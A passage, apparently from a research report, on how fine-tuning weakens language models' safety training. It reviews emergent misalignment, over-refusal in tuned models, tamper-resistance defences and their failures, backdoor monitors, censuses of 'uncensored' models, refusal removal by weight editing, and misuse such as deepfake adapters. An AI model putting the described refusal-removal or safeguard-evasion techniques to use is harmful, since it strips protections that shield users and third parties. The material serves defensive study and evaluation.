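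They also found that models with nearly the same overall rate could misbehave in quite different ways. They cite earlier work in which models trained on insecure code tended to seek control and violate privacy, while models trained on bad advice tended to recommend harmful actions. A single percentage doesn't show this difference, which matters when deciding what a tuned model may safely do.

Incoherent answers don't explain the effect either, since the usual test excludes them. Drake and Eberstadt instead counted every incoherent answer as not misaligned, which lowers the misalignment rate, and still found a clear gap between models fine-tuned on insecure code and those fine-tuned on secure code.

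For home users, the main doubt is whether they would ever have such data. Few people own thousands of examples of consistently bad advice, and a few mistakes are probably not enough. Drake and Eberstadt cite experiments on GPT-4o in which about 75% of code examples, or about 25% of health examples, had to be wrong before the effect appeared. The bakery's owner would have to give dangerous advice in 100 of her 400 emails to match the lower figure. But someone who trains a model on a sarcastic forum, a villain's dialogue or scraped health tips could reach such a proportion without noticing.

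### Tests before and after tuning

A hobbyist can check for both problems by running the same tests on the original model and the tuned one, with the same system prompt and settings. Without the original model's results, the hobbyist can't tell what the tuning changed.

The first test measures refusals. XSTest, one of the public sets that Zong and colleagues used, has 200 unsafe questions and 250 harmless ones that sound unsafe, such as how to shoot a photo. The harmless questions would show whether the tuned model has started to refuse too much. A person should read the answers rather than leave them to an automatic grader. On the 200 unsafe questions, a rise from 6 unsafe answers to 9 could easily be chance, but a rise to 40 could not.

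Emergent misalignment needs a separate test with open questions unrelated to the training data, such as what the model would do with great power or what someone should do when bored. Because the bad answers may be rare, each question needs several tries. If a model gives a misaligned answer with probability $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent answers is

$$(1-p)^n$$

A tester who reads 40 answers has about a 13% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs at a 5% rate. For a behaviour that occurs at a 1% rate, the tester would need about 200 answers to keep the chance of missing it that low. A model of this size can produce 200 short answers on a home graphics card in an evening, and reading them takes perhaps an hour.

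Ordinary questions may not be enough, though. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common countermeasures can hide the problem, so that a model behaves well on standard tests but badly when something in the prompt triggers it. The results from Li and colleagues also suggest testing with prompts that resemble the training data. The bakery's owner could write some of her test questions as customer emails, with a greeting, an order number and a question about allergies or food left out overnight.

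If the tuned model does worse, she can remove the adapter to restore the original model. Before training again, she could look for bad examples in her data, lower the learning rate, and mix in some refusals of harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues added 500 such refusals to Alpaca, the share of harmful answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 31.8% to 19.7%, still well above the 5.5% measured before fine-tuning.

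## Tests of methods that make safety training harder to remove

Adding refusals to the Alpaca data restored less than half of the safety that GPT-3.5 Turbo had lost, so researchers have looked for stronger protection. Some methods are for people like the bakery's owner, who want to keep a model's refusals and are willing to run an extra program. People who want to remove the refusals can simply not run it. Developers can also try to make a model's safety training harder to remove before they release it, but that protection has to work against people who control every weight. Websites that host models and companies that sell training can screen what passes through them, but not an adapter that someone trains and keeps at home.

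### Correcting an adapter after training

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, correct a finished adapter without any further training. They assume that the difference between a developer's chat model and the pretrained model behind it points towards safety. For each adapted matrix they compute

$$V = W_{\text{chat}} - W_{\text{pretrained}}$$

and compare the adapter's change with the directions in $V$.

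Suppose a layer produced only two numbers, and safety training had moved them in the direction (4, 3). One adapter moves them by (1, 2). The closest point along the safety direction, called the projection, is (1.6, 1.2), and the cosine similarity between the change and its projection is 0.89. Another adapter moves the numbers by (2, −2). Its projection is only (0.32, 0.24), with a similarity of 0.14. Safe LoRA replaces a change with its projection if the similarity is below a threshold, which was 0.35 in one experiment. At that threshold, it would leave the first adapter unchanged and remove nearly all of the second adapter's effect.

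A change of (−4, −3) exactly reverses the safety training, but the method does not alter it. The change is identical to its projection, so its similarity is 1.

For full matrices, the projection of an adapter's change $\Delta W$ is

$$\hat{C}\,\Delta W, \qquad \hat{C} = V(V^{\top}V)^{-1}V^{\top}$$

If $V$ is square and its columns are all independent, as one would expect for the difference between two trained matrices, $\hat{C}$ is the identity matrix and changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues report that this formula did restore safety. The algebra doesn't explain why, but rounding errors may have contributed. For their main results they used a faster formula, $VV^{\top}/\lVert V\rVert$, where $\lVert V\rVert$ is the overall size of $V$. This formula rescales each direction according to how strongly chat training changed it, so it isn't a true projection, and it can shrink the whole adapter.

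They tested the method on Llama-2-7B-Chat with rank-8 adapters. The table shows the share of harmful requests that the model answered without a standard refusal phrase. Before tuning, the share was 3.0%.

| Training data | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 95.8% | 3.0% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples | 45.5% | 8.8% |
| 1,000 dialogue summaries | 9.7% | 3.9% |
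| Alpaca | 86.7% | 6.7% |

In the first row, Hsu and colleagues corrected every adapted layer, and the model ended up almost identical to the original in both chat quality and refusals, as one would expect if the correction had cancelled the adapter. The correction did no harm in this case because the training data contained nothing worth keeping.

The summaries are a better test. Correcting about 11% of the layers removed most of the damage, and the model still scored 49.8% for word overlap with human summaries, compared with 50.7% for ordinary LoRA and 34% before tuning. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed corrections to about 35% of its layers. When the data included harmful examples, these corrections lowered the share of requests it did not refuse from 20.6% to 10.3%, but the simpler method of adding some refusals to the training data lowered it to 8.5%. Adding refusals worked badly on Alpaca,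 but the researchers added only about 10 to some 50,000 examples.

Chat training also teaches manners and formatting, so $V$ can't contain safety alone. Ponkshe and colleagues found no directions that carried only safety, which is further evidence against the method's premise. Still, the bakery's owner could try it with little effort. She would have to download both the pretrained and the chat version of her model, about 16 GB each for Llama 3.1 8B, and check afterwards that the replies still sounded like hers. Hsu and colleagues warn that someone who knows how the method works might find a way around it, but they didn't test this.

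### Teaching refusals with LoRA

LoRA can also add refusals to a model. In *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained three models on about 4,000 jailbreaks (harmful requests worded to get past a model's refusals), each paired with a safe reply. They tested the models on new jailbreaks, general knowledge and mathematics.

| Model and training | Successful jailbreaks | Knowledge | Mathematics |
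|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, original | 40.1% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| LoRA | 7.8% | 69.5% | 70.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 18.3% | 54.5% | 45.8% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.1% | 9.3% | 32.6% |
| LoRA | 0.5% | 53.5% | 45.6% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 56.7% | 56.8% | 10.0% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| LoRA | 7.2% | 53.4% | 12.6% |

The knowledge test has four options per question, so a model that had forgotten everything would still score about 25% by guessing. Scores of 9.3% and 6.3% suggest that the fully tuned models were refusing to answer, and the researchers found frequent refusals of harmless requests when they read the output. Mixing ordinary conversations into the data mostly fixed this, but 15.3% of the jailbreaks then worked on the fully tuned Llama model. LoRA gave a better compromise without the extra data. The comparison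 doesn't directly count how many harmless requests the LoRA models refused, which someone building a shop assistant would need to know.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, studied models trained to reason step by step. This training tends to weaken refusals, and restoring them with full fine-tuning tends to weaken the reasoning. With LoRA, three such models with 7 to 14 billion weights became about as safe as with full fine-tuning, and their scores in mathematics, science and programming mostly stayed close to the originals. On the largest model, rank 1 gave the best or nearly the best balance between safety and reasoning of any rank they tried.

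Their explanation is that refusal needs only a few directions of change, while full fine-tuning altered most matrices along the equivalent of 40 to 100. In a simplified mathematical model, they found that

$$\text{damage to the old ability} \propto \frac{\text{rank beyond what the new task needs}}{\text{dimensions of the old ability}}$$

Reasoning presumably involves many dimensions, so a little unneeded rank hardly harms it. By the same theory, LoRA should have less of an advantage on ordinary instruction-tuned models. Xue and Mirzasoleiman report that it did, but Mou and colleagues found a large advantage on such models. Both results could hold, because the two teams measured different things. Xue and Mirzasoleiman focused on how well the model still followed instructions and left out jailbreaks, while Mou and colleagues measured jailbreaks, knowledge, mathematics and coding. A shared set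 of tests would be needed to find out whether both results hold.

These results are encouraging for home users. If fine-tuning on emails has weakened a model's refusals, the same graphics card can handle a short second round of LoRA training on refusals. But both teams measured safety straight after the safety training, so their results don't show whether these refusals last through further fine-tuning. Anyone who receives the safety adapter as a separate file can also run the model without it.

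### A patch for other people's models

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model often has neither its training data nor the means to repeat the training, and Han and Takahashi designed their patch for this situation. The eight Llama-3.2-1B derivatives they tested had become less safe and had also lost an average of 4.8 points on resisting requests for help with cyberattacks and 9.5 points on knowledge and reasoning. The four Qwen3-1.7B derivatives scored 20.1 points lower on accepting harmless requests.

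To make the patch, the researchers run harmful and harmless prompts through the developer's own chat model and average its intermediate results for each group. The difference between the two averages gives a direction $v$ of length 1. They then change selected matrices in the derived model by

$$\Delta W = \lambda\, v\,(v^{\top}W)$$

This is a rank-1 adapter made without training. With $\lambda=0.2$, it increases the part of a matrix's output that lies along $v$ by a fifth. One patch serves every model derived from the same original. Finding the directions for a small model takes a minute or two on an older data-centre GPU.

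On the Llama derivatives, the patch raised average safety from 50.9 to 59.3, compared with 55.8 for Meta's own chat model. Resistance to cyberattack requests rose by 2.9 points, acceptance of harmless requests fell by 2.1, and general ability stayed the same. Three of the eight models got slightly worse overall. The side effects were larger on derivatives of a 27-billion-weight Qwen model, where safety rose by 5.6 points but acceptance of harmless requests fell by 7.6 and general ability by 2.5.

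Han and Takahashi also tested two earlier methods, RESTA and SafetyLock, on the Llama derivatives. RESTA adds a much larger correction to the weights. It raised safety by only 5.9 points, but the models accepted slightly more harmless requests than before, and the overall gain was the same as the patch's. SafetyLock adjusts the model while it runs. It raised safety by 5.8 points but cut acceptance of harmless requests by 13.8 points, which would make most assistants frustrating to use.

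The sizes of these gains are uncertain. Three language models graded about 276,000 answers, but all three agreed on only 22% of them, and with a single grader a gain in safety could appear as a loss. The prompts that defined $v$ came from the same benchmarks as the test prompts. The tests also used fixed requests, so they don't show how well the patch would work against people who adapt their requests to it or edit the weights. Han and Takahashi plan to release the patches in stages because the same directions could help someone weaken refusals.

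### Training against simulated tampering

A developer who wants to stop deliberate removal has to prepare the weights before release. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, do this by attacking the model during training. They begin with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as training to refuse or to suppress knowledge of a dangerous subject. At each step, the program fine-tunes a temporary copy on harmful material, as an attacker might, and measures how much the copy has regained. Then it adjusts the original model so that the next copy will regain less. Formally, it looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

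$$\lambda_{\text{TR}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[L_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta))\big] + \lambda_{\text{retain}}\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is the average, over many simulated attacks, of a loss that is low when the safeguard still works after the attack. The second penalises the model for getting worse at ordinary text or for processing it differently from before. The two constants $\lambda$ set the balance between the terms. Without the second term, the program could minimise the loss by filling the model with noise that no attacker could undo, which would make the model useless.

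Calculating exactly how a small change in the original model would affect its copy after many steps of fine-tuning takes too much computation. The researchers therefore compute the gradient at the fine-tuned copy and apply it to the original, which is a rough approximation.

Tamirisa and colleagues found that rewarding entropy protected suppressed knowledge better than the more obvious approach of maximising the attacker's loss. Entropy is highest when a model spreads its probability evenly over all possible tokens. After several hundred steps of training with this reward, simulated attackers made little progress at any stage. Maximising the attacker's loss only delayed the attacker, because the loss rose sharply in the first few steps of an attack and then quickly fell.

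The researchers tested for suppressed knowledge with multiple-choice questions from a set of 3,668 on biology, chemistry and computer security. They ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks that varied in data, step size, batch size and other settings, and they added any new attack they found that broke an early version of the safeguards. The safeguards held up far better than 12 earlier ones when the models compared had similar general knowledge, and they withstood attacks of hundreds of training steps.

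The method can also hinder harmless users. The questions test expert knowledge that is close to dangerous knowledge but not dangerous itself, so a microbiologist tuning a hardened model for ordinary laboratory work might meet the same resistance as an attacker.

### What happened when other people ran the tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) re-examined published defences of this kind, including tamper-resistant training, and found that modest changes to the tests could make a safeguard look much weaker. In some cases, it was enough to repeat the fine-tuning with different random choices, use other standard training software, or put the questions in another format. These changes are easy to make, and an attacker would routinely try several. Qi, Wei and colleagues caution against relying too heavily on current versions of these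 methods.

A safeguard that turns removing safety training from a ten-minute job into a day of trial and error would still stop some people. But a developer who releases weights needs to know how the model fares against the best of many attempts, because a single success produces an altered copy that can spread.

Later work describes the same gap between claims and outside tests. Hossain and colleagues cite Casper and colleagues' observation that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. When other researchers tested the defences, the best withstood only several hundred. If the bakery's owner trains on 360 emails three times, four at a time, her run takes 270 steps, so the best defences in outside tests would last for about one ordinary home project or a few. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues' own benchmark, some form of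 tampering got past all five specially protected models.

Most tests compare a model only before and after an attack, so two models that are both unsafe after 500 steps look equally weak, even if one became unsafe after 20 steps and the other after 450. *TamperTest*, a benchmark from 2026, tracks safety and general ability throughout the fine-tuning and combines them in a single measure of resistance. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that even a model that resists fine-tuning may not be secure, since people who run it themselves can interfere with it more easily in other ways.

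### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of pretraining

Fine-tuning can bring back knowledge that a developer has suppressed, but a model that never had the knowledge must learn it from the beginning. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data in several stages, then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch.

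The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as defences added after pretraining could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. This is the strongest result for any defence of open weights described here, and it fits the view that suppression mostly hides knowledge.

This resistance is less impressive when measured in money. *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that those 10,000 steps cost about 200 dollars, or 2 cents a step. The models withstood an attack of that size, but a determined group could afford a far larger one. The group would also have to collect enough suitable text, which may be harder than paying for the computation.

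The compute an attack needs is the number of training steps multiplied by the compute per step. Each step takes more compute on a larger model, but nobody knows how model size affects the number of steps. Larger models might need more training to recover the missing knowledge, or they might infer it faster from what they know about related subjects. The post's author knew of no rigorous study of how any safeguard's resistance changes with model size.

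O'Brien and colleagues found that their models trained on filtered data could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example from a search tool. Someone who already has the right documents could therefore supply what the filter removed. The model would still lack the background knowledge that helps in judging and combining those documents, so filtering should hinder a beginner more than an expert.

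Filtering also works only against harm that depends on specialist knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues' formula multiplies a model's willingness by its accuracy, and filtering lowers only the accuracy. That may be enough to protect against biological weapons, but it does nothing to prevent fake news stories or threatening letters, which any model that writes well can produce.

The filter should hardly affect ordinary fine-tuning, such as the bakery owner's, unless the user's subject is close to the filtered one. But only a company that pretrains models can apply the filter, and it can't do so for models it has already released.

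### Screening by websites and training services

As Dombrowski and colleagues point out, access checks and filters don't work once people have the weights. A website such as Hugging Face has the files of the models it hosts, but it doesn't have people's conversations with them and rarely has the models' training data.

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) developed a way to look for hidden behaviour in those files. They subtract the original model's weights from the tuned model's and break the difference into rank-1 pieces. They expect the strongest pieces to correspond to what the tuning taught, so they keep the 20 strongest output directions for two matrices in each layer. While the model handles ordinary requests, a monitor measures how closely its intermediate results line up with each direction and records the highest and lowest values so far. The monitor raises an alarm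 when a request produces a value outside this range.

The monitor becomes less jumpy as it sees more traffic. If $n$ ordinary requests arrive in random order, the chance that the latest one sets a new high in a given direction is $1/n$, and the chance of a new low is the same. With $t$ directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

$$\frac{2t}{n}$$

A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this formula guarantees a rate below 1% only after 256,000 requests. Real requests don't set records in every direction independently, and the measured rate was already below 1%.

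Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on nine kinds of backdoored model, made with LoRA, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It caught 93% to 100% of requests containing a trigger the first time one appeared, without any examples of triggers to learn from. It was less reliable on models that other researchers had trained to forget a subject, detecting 36% to 95% of questions about that subject. Most of the models came from other teams, which makes the test fairer, but the backdoors were standard ones that weren't designed to evade this monitor.

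The method also needs the original model, because detection from the tuned weights alone ranged from perfect to little better than guessing. That is a practical problem on a site where uploaders often document their models poorly. Someone who receives a separate LoRA file is better off, since the file is the weight difference. A rank-16 adapter can change each matrix in at most 16 directions, so if the bakery's owner tried a stranger's adapter, the monitor could cover all of those directions in every matrix it watches. An alarm would mean that a request was unusual for the model, and she would have to work out why.

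This kind of monitoring barely affects honest users, because it doesn't change training and adds only a little computation when the model runs. But it is meant to detect hidden behaviour, so it is of little use against a model that its maker openly advertises as uncensored. In that case, the website has to decide whether to host the model.

Paid training services are in a stronger position because they hold the training examples, the original model and the result, and often run the finished model for the customer. When OpenAI opened fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 Turbo in August 2023, it said it would screen customers' examples with its moderation tool and a filter based on GPT-4. Qi and colleagues showed that year, with their obedience examples and with Alpaca, that such a check can't guarantee much.

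A service therefore has to test the finished model as well as the data. Comparing its refusals with the original model's would catch both of those cases, but not a backdoor whose trigger the testers never type. If the service also runs the model, it could use a weight-based monitor to watch for backdoors, since it has the original weights and a steady stream of requests. Strict screening would sometimes turn away legitimate customers, such as a hospital that needs to train on descriptions of poisoning. People who don't want to share their training examples can train at home, where none of these checks apply.

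## Counts of altered models in circulation and reports of misuse

People have altered thousands of models so that they rarely refuse requests, and uploaded these "uncensored" models to Hugging Face. Three teams have counted the language models among them and reached different totals.

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "unsafe" or "roleplay". For *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), Lin, Li and colleagues gathered 17,104 candidates and trained a program to identify the uncensored ones, based partly on their origins. The program was likely to label a model uncensored if it descended from an uncensored model or was trained on data stripped of refusals. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) started from 17,727 candidates, which GPT-5 sorted into originals, compressed copies, merged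 models, training datasets and false hits.

| | Sokhansanj | Lin and colleagues | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data up to | September 2025 | July 2025 | March 2026 |
| Models counted | 8,608 | 11,598 | 12,182 |
| Compressed copies | about half | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Other models | about half | 2,951 | 4,018 |

The last figure for 10a Labs consists of 3,471 original models and 547 merged models, which combine the weights of two or more others. The count starts in January 2024, so it excludes earlier models but includes a surge in the winter of 2025–26.

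Lin and colleagues used the broadest definition, counting any model without proper safeguards, whether or not anyone had removed them. Their list therefore includes unaltered pretrained models, which were never trained to refuse requests. Five of these are among the ten most downloaded models on the list and account for about 50 million downloads, more than a quarter of the list's total of about 179 million (an average of 15,461 per model). Sokhansanj's search for "roleplay" probably returned some interactive fiction models that still refuse dangerous requests.

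All three teams relied heavily on what uploaders wrote about their models, so they would miss most models that had lost their refusals by accident. For example, if the bakery's owner uploaded her adapter, her description would be about customers' emails and wouldn't mention the lost refusals.

Tests suggest that most of the models on these lists comply more often than ordinary ones. Sokhansanj gave 50 requests to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Some of the requests broke only Chinese rules, such as one for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, so complying was not always dangerous. Lin and colleagues tested 84 models they had labelled uncensored, which answered 69% of harmful requests without a refusal phrase, compared with 23% for 22 models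 with safeguards. The model that Lermen and colleagues tuned in 2023 refused fewer than 1% of its test requests, so uploaded models seem less thoroughly altered, although the tests used different requests.

10a Labs reports no such tests, and no person checked GPT-5's sorting. Anyone who needs exact figures from Sokhansanj's article should also read the two-page notice on it in the same journal (Sokhansanj, 2026).

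### How copying keeps a model available

Different people mostly remove the safeguards and spread the resulting models. 10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had published original uncensored models, and 61% of them had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts had repackaged such models in compressed form for home computers, but only 24% of the original makers had done so. Three accounts made 52% of the copies, partly with automated systems that take requests from users.

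Each original had an average of 2.4 compressed copies, but a few popular makers raise that figure. Other people made about 1,800 copies of one account's 192 originals, or more than nine for each. Without that account, the average is about 1.9.

Copying makes deletion much less effective. Suppose a website has a chance $p$ of finding and deleting each upload of a model, and the outcomes are independent. If there are $n$ uploads, the chance of removing them all is

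$$p^n$$

With $p=0.9$, the site would remove all three uploads of a model 73% of the time, and all ten uploads, about the number for that account's originals, 35% of the time. Even then, copies could survive elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the uncensored models on Hugging Face had also spread to five other hosting websites.

One of the three largest repackaging accounts and its 936 copies have disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs says versions of those models are still in circulation but doesn't say how many.

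A website could still affect more files by acting against a few repackagers than against a thousand makers. But another of the three accounts has published more than 26,000 models, most of them ordinary, so closing it would also hurt the people who use those. Other accounts could probably take over the work, since compressing a model is routine.

### Programs built on uncensored models

Many people use these models through an application someone else has written. 10a Labs searched GitHub, a website for sharing program code, and found 1,643 applications that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots made up 37% of these applications, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs made up 16% each.

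A language model classified 411 of the applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 as ambiguous. The malicious category covered programs designed for hacking, fraud or writing malware, and those whose content specifically exploited the lack of safeguards. The published results have no harmless category, so a tool that summarises documents could share a category with one that might help a burglar.

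People who read the programs themselves found far fewer malicious ones. Two security specialists working with Lin and colleagues spent seven days examining GitHub projects and identified 229 that used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these (6%) malicious: 11 for role-play and three for storytelling, all with sexual or otherwise offensive content. They considered the purpose of most of the others harmless. The two teams searched at different times and in different ways, so some of the gap may be real, but much of it probably comes from how they defined malice. The 25% figure is best treated as one model's classification of project descriptions, not a measured rate of crime.

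A GitHub project may also have no users apart from its author. Users star a project to bookmark it or show approval, and the 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars in total, an average of seven each.

### Removing refusals without training

Much of the recent growth has come from what this report calls weight editing, rather than from fine-tuning. In 2024 researchers described how to find a direction in a model's intermediate results that accompanies refusals, and how to alter the weights so that the model can no longer use it. This method involves no training run and no gradients.

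This method of altering models at first required a good understanding of how language models work. A free program automated it in November 2025 and accounted for 132 of that month's new original altered models, or 55.5%. Its share was 54% in the first months of 2026. New originals rose from an average of about 89 a month in the 22 months before the program's release to about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it.

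If the program made 54% of those 338, other methods still produced about 155 a month, well above the earlier rate, so the program doesn't explain the whole increase. Its share could be higher than reported, because the descriptions of 21% of all originals in the census don't identify the method used.

Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 weight-edited models by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to the NPR report *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026). That figure probably includes many compressed copies. Automated editing can take only a few minutes, according to the same report.

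10a Labs gives no total for LoRA, but Lin and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate for the period up to July 2025. Excluding compressed copies, 1,620 models came from training or fine-tuning, 744 from merging and 548 from weight editing. Only 562 of the trained models had descriptions that named the type of training, and 492 of those used LoRA (358) or QLoRA (134). If all the trained models with no stated method also used one of the two, the total would be 1,550. LoRA's direct share of the three groups combined was therefore between 17% and 53%. It may also have contributed indirectly, since people can merge models made with LoRA.

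Fine-tuning may remove refusals more thoroughly than weight editing. In Lin and colleagues' tests, 12 fine-tuned models answered 78% of harmful requests and 12 weight-edited models answered 68%, but the samples were small and the two groups had different base models. Some of the most compliant models that Sokhansanj tested had been both fine-tuned and weight-edited.

LoRA's share of the risk depends on what people would have done without it. In 2023 it made removing refusals much cheaper, and for the next two years it was probably easier for most hobbyists than editing weights by hand. Today someone who only wants an existing model to stop refusing can download an edited copy or make one without training. Uncensored chatbots would still be widely available if LoRA disappeared, and the compression that lets people run them at home doesn't depend on it.

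LoRA matters more when the model has to learn something new. One of the GitHub applications that Lin and colleagues examined imitates Hitler. Its maker used LoRA to train a very small model on Hitler's speeches, books and letters. The resulting model answered nearly all of 192 prompts about Hitler and racial hatred, while two comparison models with safeguards refused more than 90% of the same prompts. Removing refusals would not by itself have taught the model to write like Hitler. Image models likewise have to learn what an unfamiliar person looks like before they can make pictures of that person.

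### Image adapters of real people

LoRA works on image models much as it does on language models. A user trains a small adapter on pictures of someone, and the model can then show that person in new scenes. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) examined how often people published such models without any sign that the person shown had agreed.

Three researchers from the Oxford Internet Institute found 34,439 models labelled "celebrity" on one popular image-model website, with almost 15 million downloads between November 2022 and December 2024. Uploaders had tagged 80% of the models as LoRA. Many uploaders wrote in their descriptions that 20 pictures of the person had been enough for training, and a large consumer graphics card could run it.

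The label covered more than film stars. Over 1,000 of the models had tags linking the person to Instagram, and one of those people had fewer than 10,000 followers. Hawkins and colleagues looked more closely at two families of image models across this site and Hugging Face. They identified 2,083 models of real people by their names and descriptions, and 96% of these were of women.

The count doesn't show how many of the models people used to make sexual pictures. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of them as "sexy" but only about 0.1% as "nsfw" (not safe for work). The website banned sexual pictures of real people, so uploaders had a reason not to advertise that use. Some descriptions were still open about it, including one where the uploader mentioned training on explicit material. The researchers did not generate pictures themselves, for ethical reasons.

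Paid requests are more direct evidence of what people wanted. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) examined 4,847 requests made on the same website from October 2023 to January 2025. Users offered the site's virtual currency to anyone who would make a picture, an adapter or something else for them, so people who couldn't train an adapter could get one from somebody who could. Of the requests, 323 were for images of real people, most often famous women. At least 24 of those 323 included example pictures that the website rated as mature, and some were for explicit images despite the rules.

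The worst abuse involves children. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes images of child sexual abuse, reported in 2024 that offenders were using fine-tuned image models to make new pictures of known victims. Hawkins and colleagues report that the image-model website says it has blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for such material and removes about 5 to 10 models a month. They found no models there designed to make photorealistic images of children.

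In May 2025 the website banned content depicting real people, according to a 404 Media report cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (2026). *It Takes a Forum* (2026) cites the site's own notice of the change. The Oxford figures predate the ban, so they don't show what the site hosts now. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) cites another press report that put the number of such models on Hugging Face at 5,000. Some of these could be copies of files the other site deleted, though the number alone doesn't show that.

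The evidence linking LoRA to misuse is much stronger for images than for text. Adapters make up most of the models in the Oxford count, and removing an image model's refusals can't teach it a private person's face. But users can also make abusive images without supplying an adapter. Another 404 Media report, cited in *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*, describes X's chatbot, Grok, "removing" women's clothes in public posts.

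### Reports of misuse of language models

The best-documented misuse of altered language models is sexual role-play. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. They identified the models behind more than half of the applications from network traffic, and the rest from settings pages and users' discussions.

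One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, according to statistics on its discussion forum. Others had already reported that it hosted role-play prompts involving child sexual abuse. The service banned these prompts and had begun removing them, but Lin and colleagues found that some users were disguising the subject by describing the character as an adult. This is fairly strong evidence of abusive use, because the researchers examined the service and traced its models. It doesn't show how many users took part or whether anyone went on to harm a child.

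The evidence from criminal forums is weaker. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three forums and found 32 that concerned uncensored models. About 20 advertised applications, and in the rest, users mostly shared advice. Sellers on such forums may well lie about what they offer. Some said their tools ran on an old pretrained model that had never had safety training, in which case the makers would have had no refusals to remove.

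WYSU describes several other cases but calls the evidence anecdotal. In a pro-ISIS chat room, someone claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. The Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit that monitors extremists, made the claim public. The claim shows that someone wanted such help or wanted others to think so, but not which model they used or whether its answers were correct.

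On a cybercrime forum, a user asked how to get past a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another recommended an automated editing program. The exchange comes from research by Alice, a company that tests AI models for safety and so has a commercial interest in the subject. It is evidence of intent, but the report doesn't connect it to an actual scam. Several people on X also said they had used weight-edited models to produce pornography, which may have been legal.

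None of these sources describes a conviction in which an altered language model played a proven part. WYSU also reports that people have used ordinary chatbots, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass violence. An offender who used an uncensored model might therefore have been able to do the same with a closed one.

Samuel Hunter, a researcher at a counterterrorism centre supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, worries less about the information altered models provide than about their encouragement. He told NPR that some weight-edited models respond in a cheerful tone to a plan for a bomb, which could push an isolated person further towards violence. That is plausible, but he was describing how the models behaved in a demonstration, not a known attacker.

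### Lawful reasons to use an uncensored model

Many people have ordinary reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. A novelist may want help writing a convincing murderer or an explicit love scene. Lin and colleagues found 2,369 models whose descriptions mentioned adult storytelling and 3,446 that mentioned adult role-play. They list both under "malicious functionalities", but adult fiction is legal in many countries. The same list includes 390 models for medical advice and anatomy, subjects on which ordinary models may refuse reasonable questions.

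Security specialists need to write attack code to test their systems, and a model's refusal can interrupt legitimate work. Hunter told NPR that police could use an altered model to simulate how a terrorist might plan an attack. Researchers also need uncensored models to measure what a base model can do without its safeguards, as Dombrowski and colleagues did.

Some users object to the refusals. The developer of the automated editing program told NPR that he finds it stifling for a very small number of companies to decide what is acceptable. He argues that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. He is working to keep his program available in case websites remove the models people make with it.

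His argument is strongest where refusals reflect politics. The second most liked model in Lin and colleagues' census is a version of DeepSeek's R1 that a company altered to answer questions censored in China. Someone who wants an honest account of a political protest and someone who wants help with a bomb have very different aims, but both might look for an "uncensored" model.

The argument gives weaker support for removing every safeguard. Someone who needs a model to discuss crime in a novel doesn't need it to help commit crimes. Fine-tuning on examples of acceptable fiction, with some refusals mixed in, might meet the need with less risk. But it takes more work than downloading a model that never refuses, and the result may still turn down some harmless requests.

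### From downloads to harm

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads of the uncensored models in his census, but had no download data for 837 models. A single ordinary Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads at the time. Repeated downloads inflate these figures, so the number of people who used the uncensored models could be far lower. Compressed versions made up almost half of the models in the census but only a tenth of the downloads, so the number of uploads is also a poor measure of use.

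Even an exact number of users wouldn't show how much harm they had done. A rough estimate would need four quantities:

$$\text{extra harm} \approx N \times s \times \Delta p \times D$$

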